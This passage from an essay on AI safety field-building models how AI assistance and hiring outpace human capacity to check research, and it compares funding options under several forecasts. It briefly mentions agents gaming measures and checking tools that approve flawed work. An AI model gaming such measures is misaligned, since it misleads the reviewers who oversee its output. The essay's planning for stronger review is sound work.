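If AI instead doubles the output of the original 600 people, the field does the work of 1,200 people without AI. If both happen, it does the work of about 2,130. On these assumptions, hiring and AI assistance reinforce each other, because the 460 extra people produce twice as much as they would without AI.

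Now suppose that experienced people can check only 1,200 units of research a year, where one unit is what one person produced before AI. The amount of checked research is then the smaller of two quantities:

min(people × output per person, reviewers × units each can check).

To illustrate the cap, assume that 120 reviewers can each check ten units a year without reducing their own research.

| Scenario after three years | Research produced | Research checked |
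|---|---|---|
| More people, no AI assistance | 1,060 | 1,060 |
| AI assistance, no more people | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Both | 2,130 | 1,200 |
| Both, and 40 newcomers become reviewers | 2,130 | 1,600 |
| Both, and tools halve the time each check takes | 2,130 | 2,130 |

Once AI has doubled everyone's output, the 460 extra people add 930 units of research, but the amount of checked research doesn't increase unless the cap on checking rises. To check everything, the field would need about 93 more reviewers, or roughly one newcomer in five. Training programmes could aim for that number, although turning a fifth of all newcomers into reliable reviewers within three years would be hard.

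The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the assumed cap of 1,200. The calculation also treats newcomers as being as productive as veterans, which is generous. Doubling is at the upper end of the estimates technical workers gave METR of the value AI adds to their work. A much larger increase would make checking matter even more. If AI raised output tenfold, the original 600 people would produce 6,000 units, of which reviewers could check only a fifth. Hiring another researcher who can't review would then be pointless, while an extra reviewer would be worth ten times as much as an average researcher was before AI.

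### What each forecast favours

Funders can pay for fellowships, mentors, computing or better tools for checking research. Most of the forecasters did not rank these four options, so the table shows what their arguments imply.

| Forecast or argument | First choice | When fellowships still make sense |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Computing and checking tools | When graduates can give agents expert feedback |
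| Bowkis and colleagues | Checking tools | When graduates are likely to notice different flaws |
| Cotton-Barratt | Experienced people who design measures | When they teach conceptual work |
| Africa | Senior researchers and tools for directing agents | When they teach formalisation |
| *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* | Mentors, managers and other institutional capacity | When organisations have room for graduates |
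| Lifland and colleagues | Checking tools that will be ready within months | When they are short and take experienced people |
| The case for newcomers | Fellowships, with enough mentors | When they train future supervisors |

Money spent on computing buys a great deal of unchecked research. A MATS fellow's stipend and computing budget for 12 weeks in 2027 total about $43,000, excluding housing and the mentor's time. At $22 an hour, the same amount would buy nearly 2,000 hours of agent work, enough to repeat Anthropic's weak-to-strong study about two and a half times. Agent work is the better purchase for problems that already have a reliable way to score results. For other problems, it would give reviewers more to read without giving them more time.

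Tools for checking research look useful under most of these forecasts, but they need evaluation too. A tool that quickly approves flawed research would raise the capacity estimated in the calculation above without raising real capacity. Funders could pay experienced people to plant mistakes in research papers, then measure how many reviewers find with and without the tool. They could also use the same papers to see which newcomers are learning to review.

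Funders who are unsure about forecasts for 2027 could also pay for training in stages. They might fund a month of training for many people, then a longer placement for those who can find planted mistakes or design a measure that agents can't easily game. If AI overtook human reviewers in the meantime, the funder would lose a month's support per person instead of several years'. If it didn't, the people who had passed would already be on their way to supervising others.
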